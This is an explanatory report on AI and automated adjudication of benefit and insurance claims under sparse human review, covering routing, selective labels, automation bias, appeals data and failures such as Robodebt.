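# Who answers for AI adjudication errors when few decisions are reviewed by a person

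## How AI decides most cases while people review a few

AI adjudication is the use of an AI or other automated system to decide individual claims, applications or disputes under set rules. Some systems apply rules that programmers wrote from statutes and manuals, while others are machine-learning models that learned from past decisions. By May 2024, 48 US states could decide applications for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, in real time, and 28 of them had mostly automated those decisions, according to *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025). *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of large private health insurers in the US, 44% said they used AI to adjudicate claims and 37% for prior authorization, the approval a plan requires before it will pay for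 a treatment.

AI adjudication appeals to agencies because it can handle more claims than their staff can read. An agency that buys a system for this reason will not have its staff read every decision, so it tends to use sparse review, in which a person examines only a small share of the decisions.

This report refers to four parties. The affected person is the claimant, patient or applicant whose case the system decides. The deployer is the agency or company that uses the system, and the vendor is the company that builds it or runs it for the deployer. The reviewer is whoever checks a decision, before or after it takes effect. When Wisconsin used a machine-learning model on its unemployment claims in 2020 and 2021, the affected person was an unemployed Wisconsinite, the deployer was the state's workforce department, the vendor was Google, and the reviewers were the state employees who handled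 the claims the model left undecided.

### One claim from filing to audit

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of an unemployment claim, as observed in Colorado. A worker files a claim and explains how the job ended. The agency notifies the employer, who can dispute the account, for example by alleging that the worker quit without good reason. An adjudicator then checks whether the worker earned enough in the relevant period and lost the job through no fault of their own. An undisputed layoff needs almost no investigation. If the two accounts conflict, the adjudicator sends further questions to one or both sides, and the exchange can take weeks.

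Software can be used at any of these points. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) ranks the possible uses by their likely influence on the outcome. Text recognition, which turns a scanned letter into searchable text, ranks near the bottom. Higher up are tools that summarise or translate documents and extract the relevant facts, then tools that flag suspect claims, then tools that draft a preliminary decision for a person to confirm. Full auto-adjudication, in which no person reviews the decision, ranks highest. The ranking is a useful guide, but a low-ranked tool can still determine the outcome. If the software misreads a wage figure, applying a correct rule to that figure produces a wrong decision with no visible error in the deciding step.

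The decision comes from a rule or a model. A rule, such as "if earnings in the period fall below this amount, deny", can be read by anyone with access to the code. A model gives a score instead. Wisconsin's model, which the state and Google trained on historical claims, produced a "confidence score" for how likely it was that staff should approve a claim. The agency used it only on claims it had put on hold because it could not verify eligibility immediately.

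The next step is routing, which determines whether a person sees the case before the notice goes out. In Wisconsin, a high score lifted the hold on a claim, and other claims stayed in the queue for staff. In Connecticut, a rule-based program sorted food assistance renewals by whether the household's details had changed, and caseworkers did not have to verify its work when it found no need for review. Some systems send the result straight to a notice, so the affected person may be the first person to read the decision.

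People can appeal after they receive the notice. In unemployment insurance, either the worker or the employer can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes inside the executive branch. Social Security disability claims have a longer process. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes four stages before federal court: a state office's first decision, a reconsideration, a judge's hearing and a review by the Appeals Council.

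The last step is a quarterly audit, in which the US Department of Labor draws a random sample of 60 to 100 unemployment determinations from each state and scores each one out of 100 for fact-finding, application of the law and written reasoning. A determination needs at least 95 to pass, and a state's performance is acceptable if 75% of its sample passes. Ho and colleagues calculate that states met that threshold only 52% of the time between 2010 and 2019. People did the ordinary casework in most of those years, so the human standard for AI adjudication to match is not high.

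### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

An adjudicator can wrongly deny a claim that the rules allow or wrongly grant one that they don't. Official figures often mix the two errors or count only part of the problem. In SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, the national payment error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* explains that this figure covers both overpayments and underpayments. A separate federal measure found that 45% of denials in 2023 were improper. That share includes denials in which the agency got the procedure or the notice wrong, so some of those households may not have been entitled to benefits anyway. Still, the payment error rate alone gives a poor idea of how SNAP treats the people it turns away.

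Errors can also be random or systematic. A random error, such as a caseworker missing a page, happens in one case and doesn't affect the next. When the system itself causes an error, the error is systematic and recurs in every case that shares some feature.

Decisions vary widely from one human caseworker to another. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, cite two disability judges in the same office, with the same claimant population, one of whom granted 89% of claims and the other 19%. Glaze and colleagues attribute such variation to limited training, loosely written policy and the shortcuts that individual adjudicators develop to get through their files. The shortcuts usually produce an acceptable result but occasionally do not. The variation is unfair to claimants, whose results depend on who decides their case, but it also means that one judge's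 bad habit affects only that judge's cases.

If an update changes how a program reads one field on a form, every claim with that entry gets the same treatment until somebody changes the program back. Ho and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Danielle Citron, point out that a small change to a tool can affect thousands or millions of cases. In the best-known example, the automated system at Michigan's unemployment agency accused nearly 40,000 people of fraud after 2013 and was wrong, by Ho and colleagues' account, 93% of the time. (Magesh and colleagues give a lower count, more than 20,000 false accusations.) A program can repeat an error this widely without machine learning. Martin and colleagues call the Michigan system AI-driven, but a federal appeals court wrote of its "logic trees", which suggests fixed rules more than a system that learned from data.

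People and software both make systematic errors as well as scattered ones. Caseworkers share manuals and training, so an ambiguous policy can lead a whole office into the same mistake, and Ho, Marcus and Ray treat recurring errors as a sign that this has happened. A model trained on past decisions can inherit their patterns, and software can also make isolated mistakes on a smudged scan or an oddly worded letter. Uniformity also has benefits. In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a language model that drafted fact-finding questions for adjudicators. It improved neither quality nor speed over unaided work, but it may have narrowed the differences between adjudicators. Once someone has found a systematic error, fixing it also takes less work than fixing a thousand separate ones, at least for future claims.

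### Three kinds of human check

A reviewer can step in before the decision takes effect. The Social Security Administration runs an "in-line" review, in which staff draw cases at random at various stages before completion and check them against policy and evidence. Correcting an error at this point keeps it from affecting the person but delays the decision. In *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas 2026), the chief scientist of the US Government Accountability Office defines a "human in the loop" arrangement as one in which the reviewer keeps full control and the AI only recommends. This arrangement depends on the reviewer being willing to disagree with the AI. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it, makes disagreement less likely.

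An appeal starts only when the affected person objects, so nobody spends time on decisions that everyone accepts. But this also makes appealed cases an unrepresentative sample. People whose claims are wrongly granted have no reason to complain, and many whose claims are wrongly denied lack the money, help or understanding to contest the decision. A successful appeal corrects one case, and the agency may learn nothing from it. By the early 2000s, according to Ho, Marcus and Ray, the Social Security Administration had learned that higher bodies kept sending cases back for largely the same reasons.

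In a sample audit, people decide a random sample of cases again and compare their results with the original decisions. Martin and colleagues describe regular checks of this sort on AI outputs as a "human alongside the loop". The audit usually happens after notices have gone out, too late to prevent the original errors. Because the sample is random and includes both grants and denials, disputed or not, the agency can use it to estimate the error rate across the whole caseload. The audit also helps the agency distinguish random errors from systematic ones, because errors with a common cause tend to appear in similar cases.

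The audit interval is the time between one audit and the next. Detection delay is the time between the start of a systematic error and its discovery. It can be shorter or longer than the audit interval, because an appeal might expose a fault within a week, or several audits in a row might miss it. A deployer can also use outcome monitoring, which means watching totals and rates, such as the share of claims granted, without a reviewer opening a file or deciding any case again.

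### How agencies and insurers combine them

Wisconsin let its model release benefits but required a person to deny them, and officials stressed that nobody lost benefits because of the model. This guarded against wrongful denials by the model but left wrongful grants to later checks, which were weak. State auditors found that the agency had relied on its initial testing and lacked proper procedures for monitoring accuracy once the model was live. Projected weekly error rates over six months ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%. In Nevada's unemployment appeals, by contrast, a generative AI tool recommends a result based on hearing transcripts and documents, and officials say a human referee reviews every decision.

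Health insurers mostly follow the one-sided pattern, partly because plans approve most prior authorization requests anyway and partly because laws restrict how they deny requests. Many plans must have a medical professional review every denial, Mello and colleagues note. Arizona requires a health care provider to review a request independently before an insurer refuses it, according to Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), and PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* describes similar rules for medical-necessity denials in Colorado and Washington. National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* cites a survey in which about three in four plans said they used AI for approvals and 8 to 12% said they used it to support denials. The automated share will probably grow, since the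 Blue Cross Blue Shield Association has committed its member plans to handling 80% of electronic requests in real time, Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports.

An insurer's denial often has a clinician's name on it, but the clinician may have done little more than sign it. Later checks may not make up for a hasty review, since patients appeal only a small fraction of denials and many insurers do not document how accurate their models are. Other programmes divide decisions between AI and people differently. They include the automated survivor-benefit decisions that the veterans' department's inspector general (VA OIG) examined in *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), and Medicare's WISeR trial of AI in prior authorization, which Cohen and Guariglia criticise in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*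 (2026).

### An invented agency

An invented benefits agency with round numbers makes it easier to compare arrangements, because real deployers differ in so many ways that the effect of any single arrangement is hard to isolate.

Suppose an AI decides 10,000 claims a month and grants 62% of them. The notices go out without a person reading them first, and anyone denied can appeal. Each month staff also draw 100 of the decisions at random and decide those claims afresh, which is a sample audit of 1% of the caseload with an audit interval of one month. The ordinary error rate is 3%, or 300 wrong decisions a month, including both wrongful denials and wrongful grants.

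Then a software update introduces a fault, while everything else stays the same. From that day, the system wrongly denies 200 more claims a month that it would have granted before, all of which share some feature.

| Each month | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the AI decides | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Grants | 6,200 (62%) | 6,000 (60%) |
| Denials | 3,800 (38%) | 4,000 (40%) |
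| Wrong decisions | 300 (3%) | 500 (5%) |
| Wrong decisions due to the update | 0 | 200 |
| Claims people decide afresh | 100 | 100 |

The change looks small to the agency. The grant rate falls by two percentage points, and the monthly audit includes, on average, only two of the 200 claims wrongly refused that month. But each of those claimants is refused money the rules entitle them to, and if the fault lasts six months, there will be 1,200 such refusals.

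Claimants bear the loss from the 200 errors at first, but the agency or the vendor may have to compensate them for some of it. A claimant who appeals, an auditor, or an analyst watching the grant rate might find the fault, and each month it goes undetected adds another 200 errors.

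## Which cases reach a reviewer and what the reviewer catches

An agency that has people check some decisions before they take effect can send them every denial, the cases where the model's confidence is low, the cases worth the most money, or a random share. Each choice leaves different errors unreviewed. Reviewers may also miss errors in the cases they see, because people sometimes accept a machine's mistake.

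### Four ways to choose cases

Wisconsin and many health insurers have had people review every denial, and Medicare's WISeR trial requires clinicians to do so. Reviewers then never see wrongful grants, as in Wisconsin, or grants for too little money, since those aren't denials. The workload also depends on how often the system denies. After its update, the invented agency would have to read 4,000 cases a month, too many for its review to count as sparse.

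Confidence-based routing sends a case to a person when a score falls below a cut-off. The score might be the probability that a model assigns to its preferred answer, or the gap between its two most likely answers. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, distinguish two ways this can go wrong. An "audit cost" arises when an expert reviews a decision that was already correct, and an "audit risk" when a wrong decision goes out without review. They propose running several equally accurate models and sending a case to review if the combined verdict is narrow or shifts when the input changes slightly. In their tests, this let through substantially fewer errors than a single model did, but sent moderately more cases to review.

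But several models can agree and still be wrong. If the software that reads a pay stub turns $400 into $4,000, every model downstream uses the same false figure, and each may return a high confidence score. When that happens, the routing system does not send the case to a reviewer.

Routing by value sends the largest payments to reviewers, which limits how much any single mistake can cost the agency. It misses errors in small claims, though a modest benefit may be most of a poor household's income. The federal checks on SNAP have a similar cut-off. In fiscal 2024, they counted a payment as an error only if it was off by more than $56.

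Reviewing a random share of cases gives every error the same chance of selection, so no type of error is systematically excluded from review. This is inefficient, however, because most of the cases reviewers open will be correctly decided.

Suppose the invented agency hires staff to check 500 claims a month, or 5% of the caseload, before the notices go out. Suppose also that half of the 300 ordinary errors are wrongful denials and half are wrongful grants, that they are no more common in large claims than in small ones, and that 150 of them are among the 500 claims with the lowest confidence scores. Finally, suppose the 200 wrongful denials from the update all have high confidence scores and concern small claims.

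| How the agency picks its 500 claims | Ordinary errors reviewers open (of 300) | Errors from the update reviewers open (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the 4,000 denials | 19 | 25 |
| Lowest confidence | 150 | 0 |
| Highest value | 15 | 0 |
| At random from all claims | 15 | 10 |

Confidence-based routing finds ten times as many ordinary errors as a random draw, which gives the agency a good reason to prefer it, but it finds none of the errors from the update. The zeros come from the assumptions. If the fault had lowered the model's confidence, the same rule would have caught many of the 200. But the agency can't know in advance what kind of fault it will get, so it would be sensible to spend most of the reviewers' time on low-confidence claims and keep some for random ones.

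In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated two ways to find errors in food assistance cases without relying on model confidence. A caseworker makes the first decision, and an experienced colleague checks some cases before payment. The first method was a risk model, trained on cases that auditors had already checked, which ranks households by how likely an error is. The second was a hypothetical AI system that reads the file and flags a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that differs from the pay stub. The aim was to get each state's payment error rate below 6%, because from October 2027 states at or above that level must pay part of the benefit costs.

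Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above 6%, AI flags alone brought 19 below it, risk scores alone 25, and the two together 26. Where both risk scores alone and the combination worked, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time. These figures assume that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect and that reviewers fix 80% of the real errors it flags. The finding that AI flags miss errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned, depends less on these assumptions. Massachusetts would still be above 6% even if reviewers worked through every flag. Risk scores can point to a household with such an error, but the reviewer must then search for the problem without a hint.

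### The selective-labels problem

A reviewer's judgment of whether a case was decided correctly is what statisticians call a label. The selective-labels problem arises when the rule that selects cases for review is related to how likely an error is, because the error rate among the reviewed cases then does not describe the rest.

In the invented agency, reviewers would check the 500 claims with the lowest confidence scores and find 150 errors, a rate of 30%. They would find the same number before and after the update, even though the true error rate across the caseload rose from 3% to 5%. An agency that watched the reviewers' 30% figure for signs of change would miss this increase.

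Reviewing only denials distorts an agency's view of its errors in a different way. After the update, 350 of the 4,000 denials are wrong, or about 9%, against 150 of the 6,000 grants, or 2.5%. An agency that reads only denials can't calculate the second rate. If it then retrains its model on the reviewers' corrections, the new training data will contain corrected denials but no corrected grants, so the model can't learn from its wrongful grants.

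The remedy is for reviewers to label a random sample of cases, in addition to any others they review. In SNAP, states draw a random sample of recipient households each month, and auditors re-examine the files and interview the recipients again. Chohlas-Wood trained the risk model on these audits, so it did not learn only from cases that an earlier targeting rule had picked.

Even so, some selection remains. The sample includes only households that receive benefits, so it can't show how many households were wrongly refused. The Department of Agriculture also removes households that turned out to be ineligible before it publishes the data, so a risk model trained on the public file has no examples of households that should have received nothing. Error rates calculated from that file are lower than the official ones in 52 of 53 jurisdictions, usually by a few percentage points.

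### Setting a threshold for release without review

An agency that issues some decisions without human review needs labels for those decisions. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, describe a way to collect these labels before launch. In the workflow they study, one model (the generator) produces an answer, and another (the verifier) scores it between 0 and 1 and gives feedback. The generator can use this feedback to revise the answer over several rounds.

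A release rule has two settings: the score that an answer must reach, and the number of rounds allowed. The first answer to reach the score goes out without review. If none does so in time, an expert takes the case. Let *r* be the share of all cases in which the rule releases an answer, and *b* the share of all cases in which it releases a wrong one. The error rate among released answers is then

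*e* = *b* / *r*.

The organisation sets a limit, α, on this error rate. It also sets a small probability, δ, that the method will pick a rule that breaks the limit.

1. Staff run the workflow on pilot cases, each with a randomly chosen score threshold, until an answer passes or the rounds run out.
2. An expert judges each answer that passed. The labels therefore describe answers that a rule would really release.
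3. For each rule, staff count the released answers, *R*, and the wrong ones among them, *B*. They calculate the probability of seeing *B* or fewer errors in *R* answers if the true error rate were exactly α.
4. They approve the rule only if that probability is small enough. The bar is stricter than δ for most rules, because testing many rules gives luck more chances. Of the approved rules, they deploy the one that releases the most cases. If no rule passes, experts handle everything.

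To illustrate the third step, suppose the invented agency tests a single rule, with a limit of 5% and δ at 10%, and experts find 3 wrong answers in 100. If the true error rate were 5%, 3 or fewer wrong answers would still turn up 26% of the time. That is above δ, so the agency can't approve the rule. If experts instead find 9 wrong answers in 300, the probability drops to 6.5% and the rule passes. The observed error rate is 3% in both cases, but the larger sample gives stronger evidence that the true rate is below 5%.

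Cho and Sun tested the method on questions about company financial reports, not on benefit claims, again with a 5% limit. After ten rounds of revision, 11% of the answers were still wrong, so releasing them all would have exceeded the limit. With 1,000 expert evaluations, the method could not approve any rule in 27 of 30 trials, so it released an average of 2.5% of the answers. With 5,000, it released 24%. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

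They also tried releasing answers without any expert evaluations when the verifier gave high scores several times in a row. At thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95, this released between 77% and 87% of the answers, but between 5.7% and 8.2% of those released were wrong. Requiring repeated perfect scores released at most 1.3% of the answers. Confident mistakes are again the problem, because a verifier can give a wrong answer a high score five times in a row.

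The number of evaluations needed grows quickly as the true error rate approaches the limit, roughly with the inverse square of the gap. In simulations, an organisation needed 600 evaluations to approve a highly automated rule whose error rate was five percentage points under the limit, and 16,300 when the gap was one point. Cho and Sun prove that no method of choosing which cases to evaluate can avoid this growth. A better model therefore saves expert time even if it releases no more cases than before.

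The guarantee holds only while the workflow and the mix of cases stay as they were in the pilot. The invented agency's update breaks that condition, and its error rate rises from 3% to the full 5% while its approval still describes the old system. The guarantee limits only the average error rate over all released answers, so a rule can satisfy it while getting nearly every claim of one unusual type wrong. Errors are also measured against the experts' judgment, which can be poor. Magesh and colleagues cite estimated error rates of 20 to 40% in the Department of Labor's workers' compensation system.

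### How often reviewers accept a wrong answer

Routing a case to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer notices the error. Experiments on automation bias differ widely in how often that happens. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an early study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

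More recent trials use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a summer 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three patients. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

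The effect was probably larger on the three cases with flawed advice, since the average also includes three cases with sound advice. But some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than believing bad advice. The trial can't separate the two because no group worked without AI.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy on 72 doctors, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors saw a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a wide uncertainty range (1.4 to 13.9 points). The traffic light is a form of confidence score, so it will presumably fail when all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

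*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with a task closer to clerical claims work. In it, 2,784 online workers checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They corrected 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of those that required an understanding of the rules for what counts. They spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference, and people who were sceptical of AI did better than people who liked it.

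The experiment also made some participants type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, as review software often requires. They rejected fewer suggestions as a result. They missed more errors but also made fewer needless changes, so their overall accuracy was almost the same. An agency that asks reviewers to justify each disagreement in writing, but not each agreement, should expect a similar effect.

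If these rates held at the invented agency, reviewers who checked 500 random claims each month would see ten of the update's errors. They would correct about eight if the fault looked like a typing mistake and about three if spotting it required knowledge of the rules. Even three corrections would be useful, provided somebody noticed that they had the same cause.

Other studies find much less automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found it in about 7% of cases among pathologists, who were reluctant to accept any suggestion that contradicted their own first assessment. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, although the sample may have been too small to show an effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and measured automation bias at 9% or less in both groups. Participants rejected correct advice more often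 than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment did not cover errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Those errors may be more common in claims work.

The type of participant explains some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did something close to their real job, and these included all four that found no bias. The doctors' trial and the mammogram study are exceptions because they found bias among professionals, but the trial's patients were fictitious and the mammogram suggestions were simulated.

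*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the best field evidence, which is encouraging. In a randomised trial with 4,681 observations, child protection workers had an algorithm's risk predictions as they decided which reports to investigate. The workers did not follow the predictions mechanically, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. However, they made the decisions themselves, with the prediction as one input, which is a different job from that of a reviewer who is given a finished decision to approve.

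### Two reviews of veterans' claims

Two systems at the US Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) provide evidence from real claims, though both followed fixed rules rather than using modern AI. In December 2021 the agency began using software to search veterans' records for blood pressure readings and compile them into a summary sheet. Staff then decided whether to raise the veteran's disability rating for hypertension. The sheet carried a warning that it did not cover every source and that staff had to check the rest themselves.

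VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined 60 of the first 183 claims. The sheets were deficient in 28 of them. One sheet included a reading dated 1902 for a veteran born in 1959, and listed oxygen levels as blood pressure. Staff decided 16 of the 60 claims wrongly.

The inspectors blamed the 16 errors mainly on unclear guidance. A project leader had told staff by email that a single reading could be enough, while the agency's manual called for three at a medical exam. Reading the files more carefully would not have fixed that instruction. When the agency later checked 35 automated claims that staff had decided on a single reading, 27 needed correction. At least one of the 16 errors also fits automation bias. A staff member raised a veteran's rating based on two readings on the sheet and apparently missed a third, in the medical records, that pointed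 the other way. Staff also told the inspectors that there was a risk of relying on the sheet alone.

Staff can also make the opposite mistake and overrule a system that was right. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined cases in which staff overrode the rating software's warnings or calculations. They did so about 50,800 times between April and September 2024. For three types of override, all 46 sampled cases were justified. The other two types concerned repeat medical exams and "pyramiding", which means rating the same symptoms under two diagnoses. Of about 26,600 overrides of these two types, an estimated 5,200 were unwarranted, and another 4,700 were right but lacked a valid explanation.

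Staff were right in roughly nine in ten of the cases where they overrode the software, but individual mistakes could be expensive. In one case, a staff member kept a temporary 100% disability rating in place when the rules called for 10%, which cost about $16,000 in overpaid benefits. The agency assigned its quality teams to review overrides in 2018 but dropped the procedure in 2019, partly because the lists were cumbersome to produce and most overrides seemed to be correct. One regional office had more than 15,000 overrides awaiting review, and nobody was reviewing them.

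The selective-labels problem applies here too. The inspectors sampled overrides, so their figures don't measure how often staff accepted a result they should have rejected.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in a 2022 paper that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do more harm than good. He argued that people are mostly unable to spot and correct a system's errors reliably, so the requirement reassures the public without providing much protection and legitimises systems that an agency could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works.

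Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of this criticism. They cite Green's point that oversight may sometimes be beyond human ability, and they warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. But they attribute these problems to poor design. They think oversight can work if reviewers have suitable skills, enough time, clear duties and the authority to intervene, and if other staff monitor the system's behaviour across many cases. These conditions matter in practice because the law increasingly requires human oversight despite its problems.

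The evidence supports this reply only in part. Twenty hours of training did not keep the doctors in Pakistan from being misled. In the study by Beck and colleagues, people who took longer missed fewer errors after adjustment for other differences, but they also changed more correct answers. The veterans' staff had full authority to override their software, but without feedback some kept using it badly. The child protection trial is the strongest evidence for the reply, since skilled workers with real discretion got better results with an algorithm than without one.

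The hypertension project partly supports both sides. In 2022 the agency's own quality reviewers, who had been trained for the task, checked 167 of the 183 claims for faulty summary sheets. They reported 100% accuracy, including for sheets that VA OIG had found deficient. A contractor later examined 37 sheets and found errors in every one. An official suggested that the original reviewers had lacked expertise in automation, which fits what Gaube and colleagues say about skills. But the project's leaders already knew of problems with the sheets and still accepted the perfect score without question, which is the kind of false reassurance Green had in mind.

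## Who bears the loss when a decision is wrong

When no reviewer catches a wrongful denial, the claimant goes without a payment and the agency keeps money it owes. Taxpayers or policyholders cover the cost of a wrongful grant that goes uncaught. Appeals, debt collection and lawsuits can shift either loss to someone else, though often years later and only in part.

### The first loss and what follows it

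Back pay does not fully repair a wrongful denial. An unemployed worker who wins an appeal after six months has had to find six months' rent without the benefit, perhaps by borrowing, and the late payment won't bring back a lost tenancy. A patient whose insurer refuses a treatment can pay for it, wait or go without. If the illness worsens in the meantime, a later approval can't undo that. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the US health policy research organisation KFF, cites a poll in which 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed their care in the past two years. Not all of those delays came from wrong decisions, but a patient who appeals a wrongful denial always has to wait.

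The affected person usually has to prove the error too. A system can produce a wrong denial in seconds, but reversing it may take the claimant days of finding old payslips, getting a letter from a doctor or attending a hearing during work hours. Doctors and hospitals do some of this work for their patients. In the first month of Medicare's WISeR trial, they complained of burdensome paperwork and poor communication about the new rules, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026).

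The payer bears the cost of a wrongful grant unless it finds the error and asks for the money back. By then the recipient has often spent it, unaware of the error. A $200 monthly overpayment that the agency discovers after two years becomes a debt of $4,800. Later detection therefore harms the recipient as well as the payer. If the agency waives the debt, the payer bears the whole loss.

A demand for repayment is also a decision that can be wrong. If the person was entitled to the money, the demand has the same effect as a wrongful denial, but years later. The person has to prove entitlement from old records, and the agency may already be taking money from their wages or tax refunds.

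### How many errors appeals repair

The best recent figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare for older and disabled Americans. They cover all prior authorization decisions, whether made by software or staff, so they don't isolate AI errors. In 2024, insurers decided 52.8 million requests and fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7%), according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

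For 2025, KFF found a lower success rate for appeals, 67%. That figure covers only non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers, so the drop doesn't show that first decisions improved. The latest figure for the share of denials appealed is still 11.5%, because the insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

Suppose claimants at the invented agency behave similarly. The update causes the agency to wrongly deny 200 people each month, and 10% of them appeal. If 80% of those 20 appeals succeed, the agency corrects 16 errors a month. The other 184 people bear the loss, 180 because they never appealed and 4 because their appeals failed. If the fault lasts six months, the agency will correct 96 errors and leave 1,104 in place.

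### Why the success rate is not the error rate

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7% of the denials that people appealed. That rate can't be applied to all denials, because people with a strong case, or a doctor willing to argue it, are probably more likely to appeal. The insurers reversed about 380,000 denials on appeal, which is 9% of the total, and nobody re-examined the 3.6 million that weren't appealed. The share of all denials that were wrong is surely somewhere between about 9%, which assumes every unappealed denial was correct, and about 98%, which assumes every one was mistaken. The appeal figures can't narrow that range.

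Even the 9% may include denials that were correct on the evidence available at the time, although those patients also had to wait. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a denial because the first request lacked a document that the doctor later supplied.

The invented agency shows how much the two rates can differ. After the update, 350 of its 4,000 monthly denials are wrong. If 10% of the people wrongly denied appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, there are 35 appeals and 28 reversals. Some of the 3,650 people whom the agency rightly denied will also appeal, and in this example they always lose.

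| Rightly denied people who appeal | All appeals | Reversals | Success rate of appeals | Share of all denials that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 28 | 62% | 9% |
| 100 | 135 | 28 | 21% | 9% |

The agency's decisions are equally good in both rows. The success rate falls by two-thirds only because more people with weak cases appeal.

Reversal rates on appeal are also hard to compare between insurers. In 2024, Centene reversed 95.5% of the denials that people appealed and Kaiser reversed 51.0%. But patients appealed only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials, and Kaiser mostly runs its own hospitals, so its appeals may differ in kind from Centene's. Appeal rules also differ between markets. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this gives plans a reason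 to look harder at the first appeal. That may help explain why appeals succeeded less often in two markets without automatic outside review than in Medicare Advantage. The success rate was 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace.

### What an agency can learn from appeals

Appeals can be a good way to discover a particular fault, even though they are a poor measure of the error rate. At the invented agency, ordinary wrongful denials lead to 12 reversals a month before the update. After it, there are 28, and the 16 extra cases all share some feature. The monthly sample audit includes only two of the 200 errors on average. An employee who sorted the reversals by cause would have a good chance of noticing the fault within a month or two of the first appeal rulings.

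Appeals can reveal a fault in the system only if somebody sorts them. Even then, the agency may keep using the system despite knowing about the fault, as the Australian government did with Robodebt.

### Robodebt in Australia

Courts and official inquiries have examined three large failures in detail: Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS system and the Dutch childcare-benefit affair. None involved modern AI. Robodebt and MiDAS largely followed fixed rules, and the Dutch tax authority combined fairly simple risk scores with decisions by staff. In all three, officials set out to recover wrongly paid benefits and demanded money from many people who didn't owe it.

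From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process to look for overpaid social security benefits. The judge Beach (2026) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the process used income averaging. It took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

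Averaging a year's income across fortnights gives wrong results whenever the income is uneven. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the second half. Spread over the whole year, the A$26,000 comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits.

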